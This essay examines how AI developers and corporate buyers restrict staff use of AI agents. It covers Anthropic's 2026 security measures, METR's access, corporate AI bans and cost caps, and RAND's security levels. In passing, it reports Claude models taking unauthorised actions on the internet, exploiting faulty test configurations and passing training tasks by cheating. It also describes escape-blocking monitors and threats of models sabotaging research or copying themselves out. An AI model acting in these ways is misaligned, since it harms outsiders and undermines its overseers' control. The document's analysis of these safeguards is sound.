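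This makes AI easier to adopt. Prompts and answers are tiny compared with model weights, so Anthropic can protect the weights without hindering its engineers' agents. To protect short secrets, it has to restrict who and what can read them, or where any data can go, and those restrictions do hinder agents.

### How agents added to the security work in 2026

Anthropic introduced some of those stricter measures in the spring of 2026, partly because of its own use of agents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company's security team began a company-wide effort in early April because the risks were growing faster than the defences. Claude Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic was also adding new infrastructure quickly, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the older access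 and monitoring systems "weren't built" for.

So Anthropic was using agents heavily before it added much of the security around them. The company could hardly have described the problem this way if its earlier rules had kept agents out of most work.

The spring effort reduced how many people and automated accounts had standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. An agent that runs unattended under such an account may now have to request access for a particular job. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Unlike a limit on transfer speed, a block can stop someone from sending out a ten-kilobyte recipe as well as two terabytes of weights, although a thief could still use an approved connection or remember the recipe. Like OpenAI's rule on internet access, the block also stops agents from downloading what they need without approval.

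The company published a 186-page risk report in August, covering roughly February to July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it because its models had reached the top of its best tests, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These ratings cover harm in general and don't measure how likely a theft is.

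Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out longer-term goals, which include protecting the company's models from theft, sabotage and manipulation. Sabotage and manipulation matter more as agents do more of the work, because an attacker who controls an agent could alter the next model without stealing anything. The goals also include preventing dangerous use "within Anthropic itself". Anthropic says many of the goals need large, coordinated efforts across the whole company.

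### Fewer prompts, more work

Anthropic's controls on agents can slow an engineer down a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how they work. Claude Code can ask for approval before each action, run inside a sandbox, or let a classifier approve routine actions. Suppose an engineer asks it to replace an outdated software library throughout a project, and the job takes 60 actions. Fifty edit files in the project or run its tests, eight download packages from familiar sites, and two change settings shared with other teams.

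If Claude Code asks for approval before every action, the engineer has to answer 60 times. At 30 seconds each, that takes half an hour, and the engineer can't leave the desk or concentrate on anything else. By the fortieth prompt, many people would approve commands without reading them, so the prompts would protect the company less than you would expect from their number.

A sandbox removes the need for most of these prompts. If the agent can change files only inside the project folder and can't reach the network, the worst it can do is damage a copy of the code that the engineer can restore. The engineer can let the 50 edits and tests run without approval and answer only ten prompts. If a classifier then approves the eight familiar downloads, two prompts remain, for the changes that could affect other teams. Approval time falls from 30 minutes to one. These numbers are illustrative, and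 a job that mostly touches shared systems would benefit much less.

Besides saving time, restricting its agents can let the company use them more. An engineer who has to answer two prompts per job instead of 60 can run several agents at once. A security team might also let an unsupervised agent access the training code only if the agent can't send anything out.

Anthropic applies this approach to its own staff. It says the most autonomous internal uses of agents are sandboxed or run with the classifiers from Claude Code's automatic mode. Another automated system reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. After the July incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. This monitoring reviews agents' actions afterward, so it need not interrupt anyone. The company was also building controls to stop employees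 from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

It is harder to say how much these restrictions increased Anthropic's use of agents. That use had already outgrown the older monitoring by April, so the newer controls can't explain the early growth. The newer controls may have let Anthropic avoid a general ban on agents after July, when it had more reason to consider one.

An engineer who leaves an agent running overnight also relies on someone having checked that its sandbox is configured correctly. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July, Claude models gained access to real computer systems because someone had left internet access open in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic then checked its recent evaluations and found several faulty configurations that models had made use of, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

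### What Anthropic slowed down

After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported another incident on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. By the end of August, the external and internal evaluations had both resumed under stricter rules. The internal ones now have a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the test and alerts a person.

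For several weeks, Anthropic also paused the riskier training environments of its unreleased models. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

Neither pause seems to have taken Claude away from engineers who were already using it for work, though staff may have waited longer for a better model, as at OpenAI. Anthropic introduced the pauses to prevent its models from harming outsiders. It said its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents, since the models did not have to break out of anything.

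The earlier security effort took more people away from their normal work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could resume its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers were away for ten weeks, Anthropic gave up about 29 engineer-years of product work.

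This is unusually direct evidence that security slowed an AI developer, because Anthropic itself says the effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary. But the effort mostly slowed product and model development. The engineers could presumably use Claude as much as before, and may well have used it to find weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. The measures they built had more effect on how staff use AI, since agents now face blocked traffic, fewer standing permissions and more monitoring.

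In April Anthropic also froze changes to its main training environments for roughly a month, because people were creating environments faster than the company could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The freeze delayed researchers who wanted to add or change environments. Anthropic imposed it to stop its models from learning bad behaviour, a concern that had little to do with theft or break-ins.

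### What METR may and may not see

Anthropic's agreement with the evaluator METR suggests which secrets the company guards most closely. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

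Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff must withhold customer data, material covered by legal privilege and details of model architecture. Privacy and the law would explain the first two restrictions. Architecture is the only one that is mainly a trade secret, and Anthropic said it had a high risk of leaking, Mint reported.

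Architecture is a good example of a short secret, because an evaluator could understand the main idea in one conversation and would remember it afterward. METR also works with Anthropic's competitors, and OpenAI had tried a similar arrangement with METR researchers. A METR employee who followed every rule might still find it hard to avoid thinking about one company's designs while examining another's.

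Anthropic's announced exclusions don't mention the weights. They probably don't need to, because the two-person rule and the limits on outgoing data can apply to a METR employee like anyone else. Ideas, such as details of architecture, are harder to withhold. If the internal tools include an agent that searches company documents, Anthropic also has to keep those details out of the agent's results, which requires some form of compartmentalisation.

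Anthropic treats other information as safe to show METR but not to publish. It describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, which it gives as a reason to let evaluators see more than the public can. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies, who said information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. This has led to disputes and redactions.

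Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The earlier terms were stricter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, but it redacted nothing.

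Anthropic gave METR far more access for its next study but also redacted far more of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which seems broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

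A developer's record of what its agents can do, and which research they speed up, could be as useful to a rival as a list of successful experiments. But outsiders would need that record to judge whether Anthropic's security rules hold its agents back. Even if Anthropic published its record, that might not settle the question. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

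## Samsung, Apple and Goldman Sachs: rules in firms that buy their AI

Most companies have source code, product designs and customer records that they don't want an AI vendor to see, even though they have no frontier model to protect. Some have been stricter with their staff than Google or Amazon. In 2023 Samsung and Apple stopped employees from using outside chatbots, when neither had an in-house tool ready to offer instead.

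### The 2023 bans and what replaced them

Samsung banned outside generative AI after an employee uploaded source code to ChatGPT, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea Inc. races to put AI agent on every desk* (2026). Apple feared a similar leak and restricted staff use of ChatGPT and, reportedly, other outside tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, according to ITPro's *Apple staff restricted from using ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The bank JPMorgan Chase had temporarily banned ChatGPT in February of the same year, citing its policies on third-party software. Amazon and the telecoms company Verizon had stopped staff from entering confidential information.

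These fears were reasonable in early 2023. OpenAI trained its models partly on what users typed, and it kept conversations for up to 30 days even if a user had turned off chat history. In March, a bug had let some users see other people's conversation histories. OpenAI had only just announced a business version that would not train on customers' data by default. An employee who pasted code into ChatGPT was probably using a personal account, with no contract between OpenAI and the employer.

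Samsung took about three years to reopen access. It built its own model, Gauss, but gave staff only limited use of it. 곽 (2026) reported in a Seoul newspaper article, *삼성전자, 외부 AI 허용…임원 합숙 교육도 실시*, that Samsung began a trial of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 2,500 employees in April 2026. On 12 June it opened all three to employees in its phone and appliance division who had completed security training. Samsung's ban lasted at least twice as long as Google's general rule against rival coding tools, which lasted about 15 months. It probably also hampered staff more, since Google's engineers had a strong in-house model.

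Samsung's chip division has especially valuable designs and manufacturing methods to protect, and accounts of its rules conflict. On 11 June, Nam's *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reported that the division had not yet set a date for introducing outside AI. The Korea Herald reported that it was already using Claude and would soon add ChatGPT. Both could be right if a small group had Claude before the formal launch. PYMNTS's *Samsung Rolls Out OpenAI Tools to Workforce in Major Enterprise Push* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed later that month to supply ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex to Samsung's entire South Korean workforce and some divisions abroad. The chip division therefore seems to have been only weeks or months behind the rest of Samsung.

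Samsung promised to strengthen security as it widened access to AI tools, and to set up a team at every affiliate to oversee data and models, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung bets on AI to reinvent how it works*. It hasn't said that the risk of leaks has gone away, but business contracts by then covered some of its 2023 concerns, and its chairman was pressing the company to adopt AI faster.

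Apple went further in its use of an outside model. The Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman said on a podcast in January 2026 that "Apple runs on Anthropic at this point" (quoted in Mint's *Why Apple rejected Anthropic?*). He said that custom versions of Claude ran on Apple's own servers. Jacobs infers in *Apple's hidden AI partner* that this lets Apple use Claude without putting information about unreleased products on another company's machines. The account comes from one reporter, but if it is accurate, the arrangement also moves some of the risk to Anthropic, which presumably had to trust Apple with a copy of Claude's weights.

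### Goldman Sachs and the traders' coding tools

The investment bank Goldman Sachs also banned ChatGPT, but it gave staff approved access to outside models about two years before Samsung did. Staff had to use all generative AI through one internal platform, which offered models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and kept them from showing employees data they weren't cleared to see. In June 2024, as the bank finished rolling out a code generation tool to thousands of developers, chief information officer Marco Argenti said the approach "might have slowed us down initially". He added that it sped up later work because new applications could reuse earlier safeguards, and that development times had fallen from months to weeks, according to Mint's *Goldman Sachs deploys its first generative AI tool across the firm*. Argenti was judging his own policy, but few executives admit that a security rule may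 have caused delays.

Goldman widened access to AI in stages. Engineers, about a quarter of the staff, got coding assistants first. By March 2025 a more general assistant had reached 10,000 employees, including bankers and traders, according to Finextra's *Goldman adopts measured approach to roll out of AI*. The bank was still deciding what extra controls it needed for agents.

In 2026 Goldman let bankers and traders use Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub coding tools for some months. As late as July, Argenti praised "vibe coding", in which people without technical training describe a program and let AI write it. Staff then passed their programs to one of the bank's 12,000 engineers for improvement. In October Goldman limited the tools to engineers, according to internal guidance seen by Bloomberg, whose story NDTV carried as *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers*.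 An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the rule did not apply to "strats", who combine trading, quantitative research and software engineering.

A spokesperson said Goldman lets staff experiment with a tool, weighs factors "including productivity and risk management", and then gives the tool to those best suited to use it. Another unnamed person said some traders were frustrated. They had used the tools to monitor clients' trading, model changes in the market and produce text and graphics.

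The exemption suggests that Goldman worried more about bad software than about leaks, though "risk" could include leaks. Strats presumably work with some of the bank's most valuable trading models, so a rule meant to keep secrets from Anthropic should have covered those employees first, just as Google's rule should have covered its Gemini teams.

Suppose a trader asks Claude Code for a program that calculates how much the trading desk would lose if the dollar fell. The program counts one large position twice, so the trader buys protection against a loss the bank doesn't face. A strat would probably find the mistake by testing the program on a few trades with known results. A trader who can't read the code may have no reason to suspect a mistake, and if the trader changes jobs, colleagues may inherit a program that nobody understands.

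Cost may also have been a reason for the rule, since it removed the tools from most of the bank's staff, but Goldman's statement doesn't mention cost. Unlike Amazon, Goldman had no coding agent of its own to sell. It was also the lead underwriter for Anthropic's stock market listing, so it had little reason to offend Anthropic.

Other banks have chosen different rules. BNY runs more than 400 AI-enabled applications through a supervised internal platform, while Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds the developers responsible for the code they submit, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build*. The Japanese bank MUFG built an in-house alternative to Claude Code. These banks are heavily regulated too, so regulation alone doesn't explain Goldman's decision.

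### Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton

In a set of reports from September 2026, firms restricted AI models mainly because they feared the vendor. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with many US government clients, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work, according to CNA's *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports*. The chip designer Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and relied on its own Nemotron models for internal work.

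The report on Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and companies, is weaker evidence of a rule for staff. Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable promise of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its own software. Palantir made this demand for its product and customers, so it doesn't show that Palantir's engineers had to stop using Claude.

All these claims come from one article in The Information, *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*, which relied on people familiar with the matter. None of the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. The complaint is plausible, given Anthropic's retention rule for its Fable models. Customers had also heard claims that OpenAI might have trained on user data to help solve a maths problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't train on customers' data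 by default.

Palantir had a separate reason to reduce its use of Claude earlier in the year. In late February, President Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic after a dispute over limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Palantir then had to plan to replace Claude in Maven, its military intelligence software, and rebuild parts of the product (CNA, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). In August, a federal judge ruled that the government's actions had been unlawful (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). A defence contractor that used less Claude in the spring of 2026 may therefore have been obeying the government, regardless of its views on data retention.

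### Uber's cap and other limits set by cost

Uber limits employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor. It set the cap after using up its 2026 AI budget by April. *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2026) reports that an Uber spokesperson confirmed the rule to Bloomberg. Employees can track their spending on a dashboard and ask permission to exceed the limit.

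An engineer who reaches the $1,500 cap in Claude Code can switch to Cursor, which has its own $1,500 cap, and may use either tool on whatever work seems most worthwhile. A security rule, by contrast, would normally name the code or data that an agent must not read, regardless of budget.

The cap doesn't seem to have stopped AI use from growing. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that Uber's weekly agent requests had reached 9.4 times their February level by late August, while total AI spending had been stable since April. The figures are Uber's own, and some of the growth came before the cap. Uber saved money partly by sending small tasks to cheaper models.

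It also limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, even if the model can handle a million. An agent searching a large codebase might reach this limit before it finds the relevant file, and the result would be much the same as if a security rule had hidden the file. But the engineer can start another session and point the agent to the right folder without needing clearance.

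Apple now also limits how much its staff spend on AI. It reportedly lets them use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to TechRadar's *Apple set to slash employee AI token spending*. In October 2026 it cut some engineers' daily budgets from $300 to $200 and planned a further cut to $100, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, relayed in ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*. At $200 a day, an engineer could still spend about $4,200 in a month of 21 working days. Many employees reportedly don't use their full allowance, so the cuts may not disrupt much work. Three years earlier, Apple had barred staff from using such tools.

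### How a software firm approves a tool

A firm that buys its AI normally has to approve the vendor before staff can use the product. Suppose a company that makes payroll software wants Claude Code. Its security team first checks where Anthropic processes code, which Anthropic staff can read it and what the tool can do on an engineer's laptop. Lawyers then negotiate data retention terms and check whether the company's contracts with its customers allow it to send their data to another business. A few engineers try the tool on a repository that contains no real salaries. If the pilot goes well, the company opens the tool to more staff, who sign in through a company account.

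If the security check, the legal work and the pilot each take a month and run one after another, most engineers wait three months, though some steps can overlap. Anthropic may have released a better model by then. The company can avoid repeating the whole delay if it approves the vendor once and lets engineers use new models under the same terms. This approach didn't work for Microsoft with Fable 5, because the model came with new terms.

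Published cases give only rough durations. Samsung took about two months to move from its pilot to wider access, not counting any earlier vendor review or negotiation. Amazon assessed Codex for about six months and then told staff not to use it. Goldman's reversal shows that approval can also be temporary.

PYMNTS's research arm surveyed chief financial officers at firms that were using or piloting AI agents. Forty-three per cent said they would give agents moderate access to company systems with human approval, and none would give full access. But finance chiefs don't usually decide which coding tools engineers may use, and PYMNTS asked what they would permit, not what their firms had blocked.

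About nine in ten organisations surveyed by Cloudera had reduced their AI use because of rising token costs, according to ITPro. Cloudera sells data software, so it isn't a neutral sponsor. Neither survey measures how long security approval takes, how often security teams reject a tool or how many employees use tools without approval.

A ban can hide unapproved use of AI. If an engineer photographs an error message and asks a chatbot about it on a personal phone, the company has no record of the AI use, but its code has still left the company without the protection of a business contract. Samsung's three-year ban may therefore have delayed its employees' use of AI by less than three years and prevented fewer leaks than Samsung hoped.

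### Which restrictions buyers share with AI developers

Like Google and Amazon when their engineers want to use an outside agent, companies that buy AI have to let the vendor process their code. They use many of the same controls, including business contracts, company logins, pilots and limits on who may use an agent. Their agents also need access controls, as Goldman's platform shows, because a bank can't let an assistant show one client's confidential plans to an employee who works for another client.

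Anthropic and OpenAI have one advantage over firms that buy their AI, because their engineers can use a leading model without sending code to a rival. Some buyers can get part of this advantage by running a model themselves. Apple reportedly runs Claude itself. According to TechRadar, the British digital bank Revolut moved from Claude to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and runs them on its own infrastructure. Lower running costs may have attracted Revolut as much as secrecy did.

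Companies that buy their AI avoid most of the rules that come from building frontier models. A payroll company has no model weights to guard, no unreleased model that might break out of a test, and no need to keep code written by Claude out of the training data of a competing model. Samsung and Apple are partial exceptions, because Samsung trains Gauss and Apple trains models for its own products. If either company trained those models on its engineers' code, it might need the same kind of limits on Claude's output that Meta imposed.

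## Proposals for much stricter security and their cost to research

Current rules at AI developers mostly let staff use coding agents daily but restrict which companies' agents they may run or what those agents can access. Several groups want developers to prepare for spying by the most capable states. These groups' plans would change where researchers work, which computers they use and whom they may talk to. No developer is known to have fully carried out such a plan, so the proposed measures are the best guide to how it would affect AI use.

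### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes. For each class, it listed the measures a developer would probably need to stop those attackers from stealing its model weights. These measures form five cumulative security levels (SL1 to SL5), so a company at SL4 also has everything from SL1 to SL3.

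| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through approved software, two-person approval for sensitive code |
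| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Weights on physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The first two levels are mostly good practice that many companies already follow. SL4 requires a company to sacrifice much more productivity and convenience. The company can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and may have to change how it sets up its data centres. It also needs a security team of about 100 people or more, with the power to overrule product managers and the company's leaders.

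RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies, and some of the work could take years.

The scale covers only model weights. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets and concluded that protecting these would probably conflict more sharply with productivity. Protecting an idea means restricting conversations, documents and travel. A company could also choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic secrets, which would spare its researchers most of the restrictions on daily work.

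### Preparing for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from those developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of the group's standard, and it calls for "productivity-optimised" rules. The standard has 43 controls, according to the task force, and starts with buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to arrange.

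Preparing early doesn't have to slow research much. An empty secure building costs money, but it doesn't slow researchers until they have to move in. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends government action to make SL5 an option, and says the individual steps are worth taking anyway.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. No security standard existed specifically for AI data centres when IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* appeared. Speakers at a July 2026 workshop held by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), presented an SL3 standard from RAND and the SL5 proposal. NIST has since released its own draft guidance, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

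Outsiders know little about which level developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that none of this was public. The guess may now be too low, because it predates OpenAI and Anthropic's 2026 security work.

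### Which measures would block AI tools

An isolated network blocks AI tools that run on a vendor's servers, but not an agent whose model the company has installed inside the network. RAND would let at most 50 gigabytes a month leave an SL5 network, and several people would have to approve each transfer. An agent might finish a program in ten minutes, and staff might then wait days for approval to move it off the network.

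SL4 already causes some of this trouble, because only reviewed software may run on machines with access. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much other code. A developer would have to secure them at great effort or build its own. An agent that now installs a library in seconds would have to wait for a review or write the code it needs itself.

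Requiring approved interfaces to the weights hinders ordinary agents far less. At SL3 nobody may read the weights directly. Staff can send text to the model and get text back, run their own code on a server that releases very little data, or work in an isolated room. A coding agent only needs to exchange text with the model, so engineers could use in-house agents much as before. They could also use outside tools for other work, but RAND would bar third-party services from accessing the weights.

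Researchers who study a model's internal workings would lose more. RAND noted that much of the popular software for this research gives full access to the weights, which breaks the SL3 rules. RAND's proposal would also cap how many people could have the more flexible kinds of access, at 100 for the restricted server and 50 for the isolated room.

A limit on outgoing data can hinder research severely or not at all, depending on how low it is set. For the restricted server at SL3, RAND suggested an allowance of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one researcher would need about 42 years to smuggle out a model with one trillion weights that had been compressed to 500 gigabytes. Fifty researchers working together would need ten months, which is why RAND also wants a hard cap on the number of accounts. These limits don't affect an engineer who only exchanges text with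 the model.

At SL4, the limit covers data sent over every connection out of the protected machines, including the model's answers. RAND gives the example of a yearly limit equal to 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For the same model stored at two bytes per weight, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 68 million tokens a day at four bytes each. If 3,000 engineers shared the allowance equally, each would get about 23,000 tokens a day, which an agent writing 50 tokens a second would use up in under eight minutes.

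RAND said the right threshold needed more research, and it allows a company to have several protected sites, each with its own limit. A developer could also let agents work inside the protected data centre and send out only finished code, but the agents would be running commands close to the weights. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought they would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would do severe harm and wouldn't work. Based on the figures above, a strict limit could restrict in-house agents more than any budget cap, without affecting outside tools.

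Vetting staff determines who can use AI tools on sensitive work but doesn't block the tools themselves. RAND's SL3 includes background checks for all employees and repeat screening every six months for those with access to model weights. At level 5 of the scale for algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit some methods to people cleared by a single country's government. Staff might have to live on site. A foreign researcher who failed to qualify would lose access to the project and to any AI agent working on it.

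Small project groups limit what an agent can read, as OpenAI's closed-off work on o1 did, but they don't ban agents. Starting at level 2, a model trained on secret methods has to stay within the same security boundary as those methods, so a company that wanted one assistant trained on all its research might need a separate version for each project. At level 4, the operating system labels sensitive files and passes the label on to anything derived from them, so an engineer can't paste an agent's summary of a secret design document into an unapproved program. Level 4 also bans code assistants that don't run locally.

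SL5 planners also have a reason beyond espionage to restrict in-house agents. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* treats a misaligned or compromised model as a form of insider threat, because the model might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. An agent could therefore face tight controls even if it never contacts another company.

Strict isolation could also slow the training of new models. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* warns that training one model across distant sites may become impractical or impossible if developers can't secure fast connections between them and have to carry data on physical media. The sites have to exchange updates every few minutes throughout the run, which is too often for physical delivery.

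Responding to alarms is also expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that ordinary monitoring methods may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre, and that stopping machines to contain an attack wastes computing time. If a company shut down 100,000 chips for a one-day investigation, and each chip's computing time was worth $2 an hour, it would lose $4.8 million.

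### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Isolated computers can still run a vendor's model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. Researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the supercomputer, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

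A scientist at the laboratory who studies how plutonium ages can't use an ordinary AI service with classified data, because the data would go to the vendor. Instead, OpenAI supplied the model and the laboratory ran it on a machine inside a classified network, so the scientist's questions and data stayed there. OpenAI took on a risk, because a copy of its weights was now on a computer it didn't own.

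The Venado supercomputer moved to the classified network in early 2025 and was running OpenAI's o3 by 28 August (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reported that researchers were using the machine to study the ageing of plutonium. ExecutiveGov also listed work on safeguards against biological threats. These accounts don't show how many scientists used the model or how much time it saved them.

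Security did not necessarily cause the gap of about seven months between the agreement and the August announcement. The laboratory had always planned to move Venado to the secure network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), and the official announcements don't mention any hold-up. The adoption lag is better measured from April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 to ordinary customers. Scientists on the classified network got it at most about four months after that.

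The example is encouraging for a developer that wants its staff to use agents on an isolated network, but the laboratory had an easier task because it only needed a finished model that could answer questions. A developer's researchers constantly change their models, compare many versions and need new software to do it. Each change would have to cross the network's boundary or be made entirely inside it.

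### Estimates of the slowdown

Nobody could have measured the effect of SL5 on a frontier developer in 2024, when RAND considered the level out of reach. Even SL4 would have been hard to study a year later if only a few companies had started on it. The available evidence is mostly judgement, much of it from security specialists. Only one of the 20 participants in the workshop for RAND's study of algorithmic secrets had expertise in AI research. Security specialists may understand the threats very well and still misjudge how much a researcher loses by working in a closed room.

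*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It projects separate security levels for weights and for algorithmic secrets at a fictional leading US company and its Chinese rival. The separation is useful here because the two kinds of protection slow different work. But these forecasts were made for a scenario and don't measure lost research time.

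When Google DeepMind introduced its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, it acknowledged that stronger security could slow innovation and make AI capabilities less widely available, but it gave no percentage.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024, after OpenAI dismissed him. In it, he supposed that strict security might slow a laboratory by 10 per cent. He used the figure to illustrate an argument and didn't derive it from data. The slowdown could range from much less than 10 per cent at a company that only added logins and logs to far more at one that moved everyone into isolated buildings.

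### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by its own people, and must cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't require a RAND security level or particular security measures.

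The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories have to set a goal of protecting against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to the aim of SL3. The code's measures include background checks on people who could access unreleased weights, limits on who has access, and hardened software interfaces. It also suggests running models in sandboxes so that they can't copy themselves out. Meta declined to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to the company.

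Neither text limits how much staff may use AI or forbids outside coding tools. Both could restrict agents indirectly. An engineer without access to the weights can't give an agent that access, and a sandbox may stop an agent from reaching the internet. Under SB 53, a company that promises in its framework to monitor its internal agents could also be fined for not doing so. But a developer could probably meet both sets of rules while nearly all its engineers used agents every day.

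### Whether slower research is worth it

Aschenbrenner argued for accepting the burden on research because secrets are worth little if a rival state can steal them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also presents strong security and containment as necessary for a safe future with AI. The former OpenAI researchers Will DePue and Steven Adler disagreed. DePue cited the intense competition, and Adler doubted that isolating data centres was worth it for a company acting alone.

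Whether stricter security is worth slowing research depends largely on which rival a company fears. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a foreign competitor and both advance at the same pace. If spies copy every new method within three months, the lead shrinks to three months. If security stops the theft but slows the developer by 10 per cent, the lead is still almost eight months after a year. Security would have to halve the developer's speed to shrink the lead as much as the theft would in that first year.

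The same 10 per cent slowdown is a much bigger disadvantage against a domestic competitor that steals nothing and keeps its own security loose. A two-month lead over that company would disappear in about 20 months. A careful developer could then lose first place to a less careful company whose models would be easier to steal. Aschenbrenner recognised this problem and wanted all American laboratories to accept the friction together. Google DeepMind similarly said in 2025 that one company's security benefits society much less if others don't match it.

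These sums also assume that the security works. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, in which case SL4 and SL5 would slow research without adding useful protection. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, which would make the slowdown equally hard to justify. The experts who discussed algorithmic secrets disagreed less about the facts. Most accepted that the threat was real and that strict measures would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether protecting a given secret was worth the disruption. It probably isn't worth disrupting research to protect a method that competitors will discover within weeks.

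## Adoption inside AI developers compared with software firms

AI developers' current security rules are looser than SL5 and haven't stopped them from using AI. Google and Anthropic both report that AI writes most of their new code. But a company can write most of its code with AI and still lose a lot of time to its security rules. Adoption figures don't measure this loss because they don't show what the company would have done under looser rules.

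### What the developers report

All the figures in this table come from the companies themselves, and they count different things.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 25 per cent in late 2024, half by February 2026, then 75 per cent | New code that AI generated |
| Anthropic | Over 80 per cent in May 2026 | Merged code that Claude wrote |
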